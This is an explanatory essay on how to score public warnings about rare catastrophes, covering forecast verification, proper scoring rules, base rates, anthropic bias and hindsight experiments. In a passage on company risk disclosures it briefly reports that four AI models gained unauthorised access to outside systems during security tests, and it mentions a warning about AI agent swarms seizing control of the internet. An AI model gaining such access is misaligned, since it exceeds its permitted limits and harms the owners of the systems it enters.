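# Scoring the Track Record of Public Warnings about Rare Technological Catastrophes

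## What a disaster warning claims and how it can be right or wrong

A disaster warning is a public statement that a specified harm may occur. Economists warn of banking crises, epidemiologists of pandemics, engineers of reactor accidents and, more recently, AI companies of harm from their own products. A source's track record is how its earlier warnings turned out, and it partly determines how far to trust the next one. Meteorologists have scored such records since the 1880s, a practice they call forecast verification.

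Warnings about technological catastrophes are harder to score than weather forecasts. The catastrophes are rare, so there are few outcomes to count. People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable they were (hindsight bias). And a warning that people act on may prevent the disaster, which makes a sound warning look like a mistake. Most reputations therefore rest on one or two famous calls, such as an economist's correct prediction of a crash or an official's false assurance that a reactor was safe. A fairer score needs a source's full record over some period, including the times it gave no warning. It also needs warnings that could, in principle, turn out wrong.

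### Taking a vague warning apart

Suppose a critic of a country's nuclear power stations warns that "a serious accident is only a matter of time". No possible course of events would count against this warning. If thirty years pass without trouble, the critic can reply that the time has not come yet. If a small fire breaks out in a turbine hall next week, the critic can say that it proved the warning right.

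The first step in fixing a vague warning is to name an event, such as "a power station will release radioactive material beyond its site boundary". A turbine fire alone would then no longer count. Some releases are so small that only instruments can detect them, so the warning also needs a severity, such as "large enough that the authorities evacuate at least 10,000 people". People who disagree about nuclear power can then agree on whether the event has happened.

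It still cannot fail. Only a date, such as "before the end of 2035", lets the critic be wrong. A probability, say 5%, then makes it possible to compare the critic with an engineer who puts the chance at 0.1%, and to group this forecast with the critic's other 5% forecasts. Last comes a condition: "if the regulator extends the licences of the oldest reactors". If the regulator refuses, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong. (Warnings that themselves bring about the refusal raise a separate difficulty.) The whole thing now reads:

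*If the regulator extends the licences of the oldest reactors, there is a 5% chance that before the end of 2035 a power station will release radioactive material beyond its site boundary and the authorities will evacuate at least 10,000 people.*

That would make a poor headline, but somebody could score it.

Warners put the probability in words more often than any other part of a warning, and people interpret those words differently. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, meant odds of about 65%, but a State Department official who read the estimate had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked colleagues what they took the phrase to mean, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the case in *How to Improve the Accuracy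 of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015). The invasion never came, but nobody can say how far that counts against the estimate, because the people who produced it disagreed so widely about what it meant.

Vague wording also loses information. Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) took 888,328 numerical forecasts and rounded them to match the precision of common verbal expressions, including some that guidance for intelligence analysts recommends. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons. The forecasts concerned ordinary geopolitical questions, not catastrophes. Still, "unlikely" can mean either 1% or 5%, and that difference matters a good deal when the warning is about a reactor.

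### Four outcomes

Once a warning specifies an event and a date, there are four possible outcomes. For example, an inspectorate might oversee 50 chemical plants. Each January for 20 years, it either warns that a plant will have a serious accident that year or says nothing, and it does this for each plant. That gives 1,000 plant-years. The counts below are invented.

| | Accident | No accident | Total |
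|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 6 (hits) | 34 (false alarms) | 40 |
| **No warning** | 4 (misses) | 956 (correct silences) | 960 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of accidents that the inspectorate warned of, which was 6 out of 10, or 60%. Of the 40 warnings, 34 were false, or 85%. The warnings would still be useful to an insurer, because plants under a warning had an accident 15% of the time and the others about 0.4% of the time. Plants under a warning were therefore about 36 times as likely to have an accident.

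The inspectorate gave a false alarm in 34 of the 990 plant-years without an accident, or 3.4%. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, calls this the false alarm *rate*, and calls the 85% of warnings that were false the false alarm *ratio*. The two are easy to confuse, and because both are correct, the inspectorate's supporters can quote the lower figure and its critics the higher one.

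If the inspectorate instead warned about every plant every January, it would score 10 hits, no misses and 990 false alarms. Its hit rate would be 100%, but its warnings would be worthless because they would no longer separate one plant from another. A commentator who predicts a financial crash every year for 40 years, and is right in two of them, also has a 100% hit rate, but 95% of the warnings are false. *Forecast verification* therefore advises reading the hit rate only alongside the false alarm ratio.

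A forecaster who never warns can also look accurate. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado predictions, over 96% of which were correct. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) reviews his figures: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct predictions of no tornado. Critics noticed at once that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been correct in 98.2% of cases. But Finley did have skill, because his 100 tornado predictions produced about 15 times as many hits as chance would have. Percentage correct hides this skill because most of the cases are correct predictions of no tornado, and later scoring formulas try to correct for that.

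A large share of false alarms is not a fault in itself. Ebert and Milne quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy's observation that forecasters generally over-warn about rare, severe events because people consider a miss more serious than a false alarm. Over-warning may be the right policy in some cases, such as fog at an airport.

The bottom right-hand cell, which counts correct silences, is the hardest to fill in outside meteorology. Finley had a fixed list of places and times, so every silence was recorded. A newspaper columnist has no such list, so nobody can say how many disasters the columnist considered last year and decided not to mention. Ebert and Milne point out that when the number of correct silences is unknown, it is doubtful whether anyone can tell if a record beats chance, and it may be impossible. The number is usually available for tornadoes and avalanches, but for public warnings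 someone has to construct it by fixing a list of possible disasters and a period in advance.

### Base rates and reference classes

The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. In the table, 10 accidents in 1,000 plant-years give a base rate of 1% per plant-year. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a plant should start with that figure. The set of past cases used to calculate it is called the reference class.

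The estimate depends on which class is chosen. Suppose plants over 40 years old account for 200 of the plant-years and 6 of the accidents, a rate of 3%, while plants with automatic shutdown systems account for 300 plant-years and one accident, or about 0.3%. An old plant with automatic shutdown belongs to both groups and to the full set, so its chance of an accident can be correctly calculated as 1%, 3% or 0.3%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability, including the view of it as personal belief, have their own versions of the problem, which is usually thought to affect only people who define probability as frequency. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* finds that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently when someone is making many predictions at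 once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A warning about a single unprecedented catastrophe is an individual case, so these tools cannot solve the problem there.

Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, describe problems with the data forecasters rely on. Defining an event narrowly leaves few past cases to learn from, so it is easier to predict a year's terrorist attacks of all kinds than a week's terrorist kidnappings. Old cases mislead once the underlying system has changed. The worst events are so rare that the sample may contain none, which tempts people to treat them as impossible.

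Magnetic storms can bring down power grids, but there have been few severe ones from which to estimate their frequency. *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (National Academies, 2022) records a workshop at which Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey noted that the storms of 1859 and 1921 look statistically like 500-year events, yet there have been two since 1859. Most of this apparent contradiction comes from starting the count in the year of the first storm. If the true rate is one in 500 years, the chance of two or more storms in the 163 years to 2022 was roughly 4%. If we leave out the 1859 storm because it set the starting date, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one more in the same period, which is about 28%.

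### What one year can tell

Forecasters are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it rains on 10% of the days for which they gave a 10% chance of rain. A forecast can be excellent even when the event is very improbable. Goodwin and Wright give the example of the UK national lottery, where any one set of numbers had exactly 1 chance in 13,983,816 of being drawn.

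The true odds of a disaster are unknown, so we can only check a forecaster's calibration by counting how often the predicted disasters happen. When the probabilities are small, this takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated disasters has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them happen. With 100 such forecasts, the expected number of disasters is five, and anything from one to nine would be unremarkable.

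A year without a disaster does not refute a 5% annual forecast, which implies a 95% chance of such a year. If the forecast is right, the chance of 14 such years in a row is about 49%, and the run must reach 59 years before its chance falls below 5%. One disaster does not prove the forecast right either, but it is evidence, and its strength depends on the rival forecast. It favours a 5% forecast over a 0.1% forecast by 50 to 1, but it favours a 50% forecast over the 5% one by 10 to 1. Journalists routinely skip this comparison. Tetlock and Gardner cite a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health-care law. When the court upheld the law, a *New York Times* writer declared the market wrong, although the market had left a 25% chance of that result.

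A warning can be judged right or wrong only if someone can determine whether the event occurred. Resolution means deciding this under criteria fixed beforehand. Without fixed criteria, the warner's friends and critics will each decide afterwards in their own favour. Meteorologists also use "resolution" to mean a forecaster's ability to sort occasions into groups with different outcome rates.

### Who warns, and what they leave behind

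Commentators issue warnings in columns, books and interviews, usually without a probability and often without a date, and readers remember the ones that came true. Even organised forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed past exercises in long-range forecasting but yielded little of value. The forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, they seldom came with a degree of confidence, and most could not be compared with a simple baseline method.

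Scientists leave better material to score, but it mixes forecasts with scenarios. Madhav Marathe of the University of Virginia told the National Academies workshop about a COVID-19 model that made forecasts four weeks ahead. Marathe's group could check these against actual cases, hospitalisations and deaths, and they were reasonably accurate except when cases suddenly jumped. The group also produced scenarios, which trace what might follow from a set of assumptions and so can't be checked against real outcomes in the same way. If a newspaper reports a scenario's death toll as a prediction and fewer people die, the modellers are blamed for a false alarm they didn't issue.

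Government agencies come closest to issuing fully specified warnings. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) was published on 14 July 2026, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains its method. The register gives a future pandemic a 5–25% likelihood within five years, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill. This specifies an event, a severity, a window and a probability, but two things still make it hard to score. The top of the probability band is five times the bottom, and the scenario is a "reasonable worst case", so it is unclear what to record if a pandemic makes 15% of people ill. The register's great advantage is that it covers 87 separate risks. If twenty of them sit in the 5–25% band, between one and five should occur within their windows, though the count could fall outside that range by chance or because one failure can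 set off others.

Companies warn investors about risks because securities law obliges them to. Anthropic, the AI developer, filed to sell shares in October 2026, and it warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, against 15,600 in Meta's. A company has much to fear from omitting a risk that later materialises and little from listing one that never does, which pushes any prospectus towards warning about every possible risk. Disclosures of past events are more informative. For example, Mills notes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

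In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in a year, or perhaps only six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents with the power to seize control of the whole internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). He gave no probability for this. Nolan writes that Amodei has also put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, but gives no date by which this would happen. If it did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

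### Reassurances are forecasts too

A statement that a disaster will not happen, or almost certainly will not, is a forecast about the same event as a warning, so it needs the same parts and should be scored the same way. An official UK page on *Civil nuclear accident* risk describes such an event as "of very low likelihood". If an accident happened, the officials responsible could fairly answer that unlikely things sometimes happen. Like "only a matter of time", the phrase is consistent with any outcome, so it can't be refuted.

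A risk estimate is easier to check when it is given as a number than when it is worded vaguely. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Feynman remarked that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

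Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. If the risk was the same on every flight, the chance of at least one loss by then was 22% under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and about 1 in 4,000 under the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. A loss was therefore almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. This does not establish that the risk was 1 in 100, since 1 in 30 would fit the record as well or better. Feynman was also writing after the accident, when hindsight may have affected what people told the inquiry. The 24 earlier safe flights had given little reason to prefer the managers' figure, because a run like that would happen 79% of the time if the true risk were 1 in 100.

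## How scoring rules work when the event almost never happens

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, so that a judge can compare forecasters. Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of one kind of catastrophe at 1% a year, forecaster B puts it at 5%, and each repeats the same forecast every January. At least one of them is wrong, but the event is so rare that it takes decades of outcomes to find out which. The number of decades depends partly on the scoring rule.

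### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published one of the two common scores in 1950. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let *x* be 1 if the catastrophe happens that year and 0 if it doesn't:

*Brier score = (p − x)²*

The statistician I. J. Good published the other in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

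*Logarithmic score = −ln p after a catastrophe, −ln(1 − p) after a quiet year*

Lower is better on both.

| | Quiet year | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Brier score, A (1%)** | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| **Brier score, B (5%)** | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| **Logarithmic score, A (1%)** | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| **Logarithmic score, B (5%)** | 0.051 | 2.996 |

Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% each year and forecaster B puts it at 5%. On the Brier score, A gains 0.0024 on B in a quiet year and loses 0.0776 in a year with a catastrophe, so one catastrophe cancels A's lead from about 32 quiet years. On the logarithmic score, A gains 0.041 in a quiet year and loses 1.609 in a year with a catastrophe, so one catastrophe cancels about 39 quiet years.

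Until the first catastrophe, whoever gives the lowest probability always leads. A third forecaster who had said 0% would be ahead of A, so A's lead after ten years without a catastrophe is little evidence of skill.

### Why honesty pays

A score is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Two lines of algebra show that the Brier score is proper. If the forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

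*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²*
*= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

The last term does not depend on *p*, and the squared term is smallest when *p* = *q*. The logarithmic score is also proper, because its expected value, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is smallest when *p* = *q*.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a judge drops the square and makes the penalty the distance between *p* and the outcome. B, who believes 5%, should then expect a penalty of 0.05 + 0.9*p*, which is smallest if B announces that the catastrophe is impossible. The same goes for any event that a forecaster thinks less likely than not, so under this rule anyone who honestly warns of a rare disaster should expect a larger penalty than if they had called it impossible.

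Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast scores better on average than the true probability, but proper rules can rank two wrong forecasts differently. If A forecasts 1% a year, B forecasts 5%, and the true rate is 2.7%, A does better in the long run on the Brier score and B does better on the logarithmic score. The Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true rate, and 2.7 is closer to 1 than to 5. The logarithmic score depends more on ratios, and 2.7% is almost three times A's forecast but more than half of B's.

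In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) finds the same kind of disagreement among scores for forecasts of quantities. In his example, the outcomes follow a bell curve, one forecaster's curve is too wide, and another's is too narrow by the same factor. The logarithmic score favors the wide curve, while the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities, favors the narrow one. The two curves tie on a third proper score.

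Du recommends always including the logarithmic score, because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. This reason matters for forecasts of quantities such as a death toll. A forecaster might give equal odds to a few hundred deaths and several million, and rule out anything in between. A toll in between would still earn the forecast its best possible continuous ranked probability score. The argument doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no" and every score depends on that one number.

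### Small probabilities and stated zeros

The algebra above also shows why the Brier score is insensitive to rare events. A forecaster who says *p* when the truth is *q* loses (*p* − *q*)² a year on average. If A is exactly right, B loses 0.0016 a year, while someone who calls the catastrophe impossible loses only 0.0001, so the Brier score rates a flat denial much better than B's forecast. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* that for any event with a true chance below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true figure.

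Very different estimates of a rare event's probability can earn nearly the same Brier score. NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Over the 25 flights up to and including Challenger, the engineers' figure earns an average Brier score of 0.0393 and the managers' figure 0.0400, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. The total logarithmic scores favor the engineers far more clearly, at 4.8 for the engineers and 11.5 for the managers.

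Each time a forecaster divides a small probability by ten, the logarithmic penalty after a catastrophe rises by 2.3. It reaches 13.8 for a forecast of one in a million and is infinite for a forecast of zero, which no later run of good forecasts can repair. Statisticians have a maxim against such forecasts, Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. Forecasts of zero also prevent learning, because a person who starts from zero and updates by the rules of probability will stay at zero whatever the evidence.

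Officials sometimes say that an accident "cannot happen", and a judge who wants to score them has to replace the implied zero with a small probability. If an accident does happen, reading the phrase as 1 in 10,000 gives a score of 9.2, and reading it as one in a million gives 13.8. The judge's choice can affect the official's overall score more than anything else in the record.

Serafini and colleagues suggest matching the score to the purpose. They think the logarithmic score may be right where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in a public alarm system, and the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence does less harm. That favours the logarithmic score for catastrophes, although the score from one terrible year can then dominate a whole record. Scoring only the years with a catastrophe would be worse, because it rewards whoever always predicts one. Lerch (2012), in *Verification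 of probabilistic forecasts for rare and extreme events*, calls this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

### How many quiet years it takes

The difference between two logarithmic scores converts directly into odds. A quiet year has a probability of 0.99 if A is right and 0.95 if B is right, so it favours A by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. Over twenty quiet years, these odds multiply to only about 2.3 to 1. Someone who initially thought A and B equally likely to be right would now give A a probability of about 70%.

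Suppose A puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, B puts it at 5%, and the odds on which of them is right start out even. Reaching 10 to 1 in A's favour takes about 56 quiet years in a row, and even if A is right, the chance of such a run is only 57%. One catastrophe shifts the odds fivefold towards B, and A then needs about 95 quiet years in all, counting those before and after it, to reach 10 to 1. Allowing for such setbacks, it takes about 93 years on average to reach 10 to 1 in A's favour if A is right. If B is right, it takes about 70 years on average to reach at least 10 to 1 in B's favour.

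Smaller probabilities take even longer to tell apart. If a third forecaster says 0.1% a year, about 254 years must pass without a catastrophe before the odds favour that figure over A's by 10 to 1. Many of the technologies people now warn about have existed for less than a quarter of that time.

### The rule of three

A judge with no rival forecast for comparison can still estimate an upper limit on the annual chance of an event that has not happened. If that chance is *p*, the probability of *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. This is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

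After 20 quiet years, the rule gives an upper bound of about 15% a year (the exact figure is 13.9%, and the approximation improves beyond about 30 trials). A's and B's forecasts are both well below that, as is a forecast of 10%. The bound falls to B's 5% after about 60 quiet years and to A's 1% after about 300.

Drug companies use the rule when a trial turns up no case of a feared side effect. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none of them has the side effect, the bound is 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It also notes that when a side effect appears only after a drug is on sale, regulators want companies to use the bound to assign its frequency, which can make the official frequency higher than the real one.

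Using an upper bound as an estimate can overstate the risk. Suppose a government faces 20 separate hazards, none of which has caused a disaster in 20 years. If it cautiously uses the upper bound for each in its plans, it will be planning for nearly three disasters a year. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler and colleagues (2002) write that "it is better to be candid than conservative," warning that this kind of conservatism can backfire when the bounds are used in later calculations.

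They recommend starting from a prior, a statement of what was believable before the data came in, and basing it on real knowledge. Priors meant to represent ignorance give different estimates. After 20 years without a catastrophe, one standard prior, which treats all probabilities as equally likely, gives a 4.5% chance of a catastrophe next year, close to B's figure. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.4%. With so little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the prior should at least draw on relevant evidence, such as the failure rates of similar machines.

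### Testing scores on earthquakes

Earthquake scientists deal with the shortage of events by making thousands of forecasts at once. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, runs experiments that test rival models' forecasts against later earthquakes. A typical experiment divides a country into squares a tenth of a degree on each side. Each model gives the probability of at least one earthquake above a certain magnitude in each square over a set period, such as five years.

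Serafini and colleagues tested which scores rank such models correctly. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real earthquakes, so they simulated earthquakes from probabilities they had chosen. The simplest version has 10,000 cells, all with the same true probability, and compares two forecasts, 0.1% per cell and a third of that. (The higher figure is similar to one estimate of the chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, made in the days before the city's 2009 earthquake.) The researchers then calculated a confidence interval for the difference in score and declared a winner only if the interval excluded zero.

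Most comparisons had no winner. When the true probability was 0.1%, 79% of comparisons were undecided under the Brier score and 70% under the logarithmic score. When the lower figure was true, about 85% were undecided under either score. The wrong forecast won at most 5 times in 10,000.

The study gives no single number of cells that is enough, because the number depends on how far apart the forecasts are, but the chance of a verdict rises as cells are added. If the same test is extended to larger grids, it takes about 60,000 cells for the Brier score to pick the right forecast roughly four times in five, whichever of the two is true. At that size, the higher forecast implies 60 cells with an earthquake and the lower one 20. With 10,000 cells, the expected counts are only 10 and about 3, so luck can easily hide the difference. The number of events limits what a score can show, even when there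 are many empty cells.

Serafini and colleagues recommend running this kind of check before looking at any outcomes, and the same advice applies to public warnings. Anyone who plans to compare two commentators over ten years can work out beforehand whether that could be long enough to tell them apart, which it very probably is not for A and B.

The score that failed was the parimutuel gambling score, which the Collaboratory had used in its own experiments. It treats forecasters as gamblers who share a pot. Those who gave the outcome a higher probability than the group's average win, and the others lose. The score is proper with two forecasters but not with three or more. Suppose the true chance is 1%, A says 1%, B says 5%, and a third forecaster, Z, says 0%. The average forecast is 2%. Z's expected winnings each year are then twice A's, and both come from B's losses. Because B's forecast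 pulls the average above the true chance, a forecaster can expect to win more by going below the true chance than by stating it.

In the earthquake simulation, Serafini and colleagues also scored each forecast separately against a reference model whose probabilities were five times those of the higher forecast. Even when the higher forecast was exactly right, the gambling score favored the lower one 33% of the time and almost never favored the right one. The direction of the error depends on the other forecasters. If they are too complacent, the score rewards exaggeration. The researchers mention both "crying wolf" and false reassurance as dangers. Newspaper readers use something close to this score when they admire whichever pundit stood furthest from the consensus.

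### Pooling smaller and related events

A and B could settle their dispute much sooner by forecasting for more places. If each applied their annual figure to 20 similar countries, a year without the event in any of them would supply 20 quiet results, and the 56 needed to reach 10 to 1 would take less than three years.

This works only if the 20 countries are independent trials. Banking crises and epidemics spread between countries, and if the catastrophe always struck all 20 together, a year without one would be one result, not 20. A single disaster would also count against A 20 times. Earthquakes are also correlated, since one large shock sets off others nearby. Serafini and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals treat cells as independent when real cells are not, and they suggest a statistical test that allows for the correlation.

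Pooling also assumes that the countries are alike, or that the forecaster has said how they differ. Forecaster A could be right about 19 well-run countries and badly wrong about the twentieth, and the pooled score would still look excellent.

Another way to get more data is to count smaller events of the same kind and extrapolate to larger ones. Factory managers have long done this with near misses. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, proposed that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, notes that people call this ratio a law although it was only an estimate. If the ratio held everywhere, we would expect two major injuries at a plant with 600 recorded near misses, and an inspector could score a safety forecast before any major injury occurred.

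A manager who fits handrails may halve the number of slips but do nothing about the pressure vessel that could kill 30 people. Near misses then fall while the risk of a catastrophe does not change. Estimating that risk from the number of smaller events is safest when small and large events share a cause and differ mainly in size, and when there are enough medium-sized events to check the assumed ratio of small events to large ones.

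### Forecasting how bad it will be

A yes-or-no score doesn't measure severity. An epidemic that kills just over a million people and one that kills fifty million both count as "more than a million deaths", although people most want a warning of the second. Other scores cover whole ranges of outcomes, but earlier work had shown that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, meaning wrong probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. An error far enough into the tail affects so few cases that its effect on the average score can be arbitrarily small. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining several scores does not help, and weighted scores, which emphasise extreme outcomes, have the same limitation.

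They propose checking calibration in the tail directly. For daily rainfall, their case study, a high threshold might be 50 millimetres. Rain should exceed that threshold as often as the forecasts implied. When it does, the amounts above the threshold should also be distributed as the forecasts implied. For instance, a tenth of those days should exceed the level that the forecasts gave a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, given more than 50 millimetres of rain. A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold ever more closely as the threshold rises.

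Both checks are needed. A forecaster who doubles the true probability of every rainfall amount above 50 millimetres predicts twice as many very wet days as there are, but gets the severity of those days exactly right. Another may predict the right number of very wet days on average and still badly underestimate how much rain falls on them.

Allen and colleagues had many days of European rain to work with, but far fewer pandemics and reactor accidents exceed any threshold worth worrying about. A judge can test forecasts of these events at moderate severities, but trusting them beyond the worst case on record requires assuming that the pattern continues.

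### What survivors can observe

If the catastrophe is human extinction, A's lead grows every year that humanity survives, and B can never be scored as right because nobody would be left to do the scoring. Tournament organisers have had to find other ways of scoring questions like this. A long past without an event normally suggests that the event is rare, but as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, even if extinctions are common.

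*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a simple model to show how much survivors can underestimate a risk. Suppose each of 1,000 planets like Earth has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption within a million years, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of the 500 planets with an eruption, 50 still have inhabitants, as do all 500 without one. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who used that frequency to estimate the risk would get 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

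The error grows with the deadliness of the event. If no one ever survived an eruption, every inhabited planet would have a record free of eruptions whatever the true risk, and on this argument the record would be worthless as evidence. A chemical accident, by contrast, leaves many people alive to record it. The absence of past disasters is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of smaller disasters.

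The main objection is that survival is itself evidence. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this evidence exactly cancels the bias, and the 1,000 planets can illustrate how. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with no eruption on record wonder whether the risk is 50% or 5%. A planet has a 95% chance of a quiet past at the lower risk and a 50% chance at the higher, so their record favours the lower risk by 1.9 to 1. If they take their own existence for granted and consider only inhabited planets, those chances become 99.5% and 91%, and the record favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1. But 955 planets would be inhabited at the lower risk and only 550 at the higher, so their existence favours the lower risk by 1.74 to 1. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.74 gives 1.9 again.

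The dispute is therefore about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Crisford thinks they must, and imagines a player who picks at random between two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who swap do so about once in 1,000. If survival carried no information about which gun the player had picked, keeping it or swapping it would make no difference.

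A reader of the essay replied that people must leave their own survival out of the calculation if they could never have observed the alternative. Crisford grants that the bias would be real if there were very many inhabited planets and people reasoned as if they were random members of the group of observers at the same stage of history, but he finds that choice of group arbitrary. The gun example is hard to dismiss for anyone who has to act on the answer.

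The bias may be small for humans in any case. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds the annual chance of extinction from natural causes using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. The rule of three would put that chance below about 1 in 67,000. The paper instead gives bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000. If the annual chance were above the first, humans would have had less than a 10% chance of surviving this long, and if it were above the second, less than a one-in-a-million chance.

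They then suppose that a species needs time to develop language and science before it can study its own past. If the timing of that step is partly random, the bounds change by less than a factor of two in their basic model. If extinction rates were high, only species that took the step unusually fast would survive to study their past, and their histories would be shorter than 200,000 years. The bounds no longer hold only if the step always takes about as long as it took humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

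They also pool related cases whose outcomes had little effect on whether humans would exist to count them. The highest mammal extinction rate they cite is about 1 per 560,000 years for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record has 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. These figures are all consistent with the bounds. Only very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with them, since by one estimate they occur every 17,000 years. But humans survived an exceptionally large one 74,000 years ago, and few related species show signs of a population collapse at that time.

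None of this limits the risk from recent inventions. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so even with no allowance for survivorship, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7% on the annual chance that they cause human extinction. That is more than 500 times the limit of 1 in 14,000 for all natural causes together.

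## Experiments on hindsight, outcomes and false alarms

A scoring rule needs a probability stated in advance. Most public warnings come without one, so people judge them from memory, already knowing what happened. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the Pearl Harbor attack describes how American officials received signs of the attack among a mass of irrelevant ones. Afterwards the real signs stood out, and critics blamed the naval commander for missing them. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced his doctoral research. He wanted to measure hindsight bias in experiments and separate it from what people legitimately learn from an outcome.

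### Knowing how it ended

Fischhoff published the experiments in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). He gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group of students read the account with no ending. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of those four groups got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. These are the average answers of 100 students who read about the Gurkha war:

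| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| **British victory** | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| **Gurkha victory** | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| **Stalemate, no peace settlement** | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| **Stalemate with a peace settlement** | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using two historical events and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened thought it more probable than students who read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. The odds rose most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, which is a concern for judging warnings about rare disasters, although no outcome in the study started below 6%.

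The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the account, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. Investigators who read old memos after an accident are likely to find some of them more telling than anyone could have at the time.

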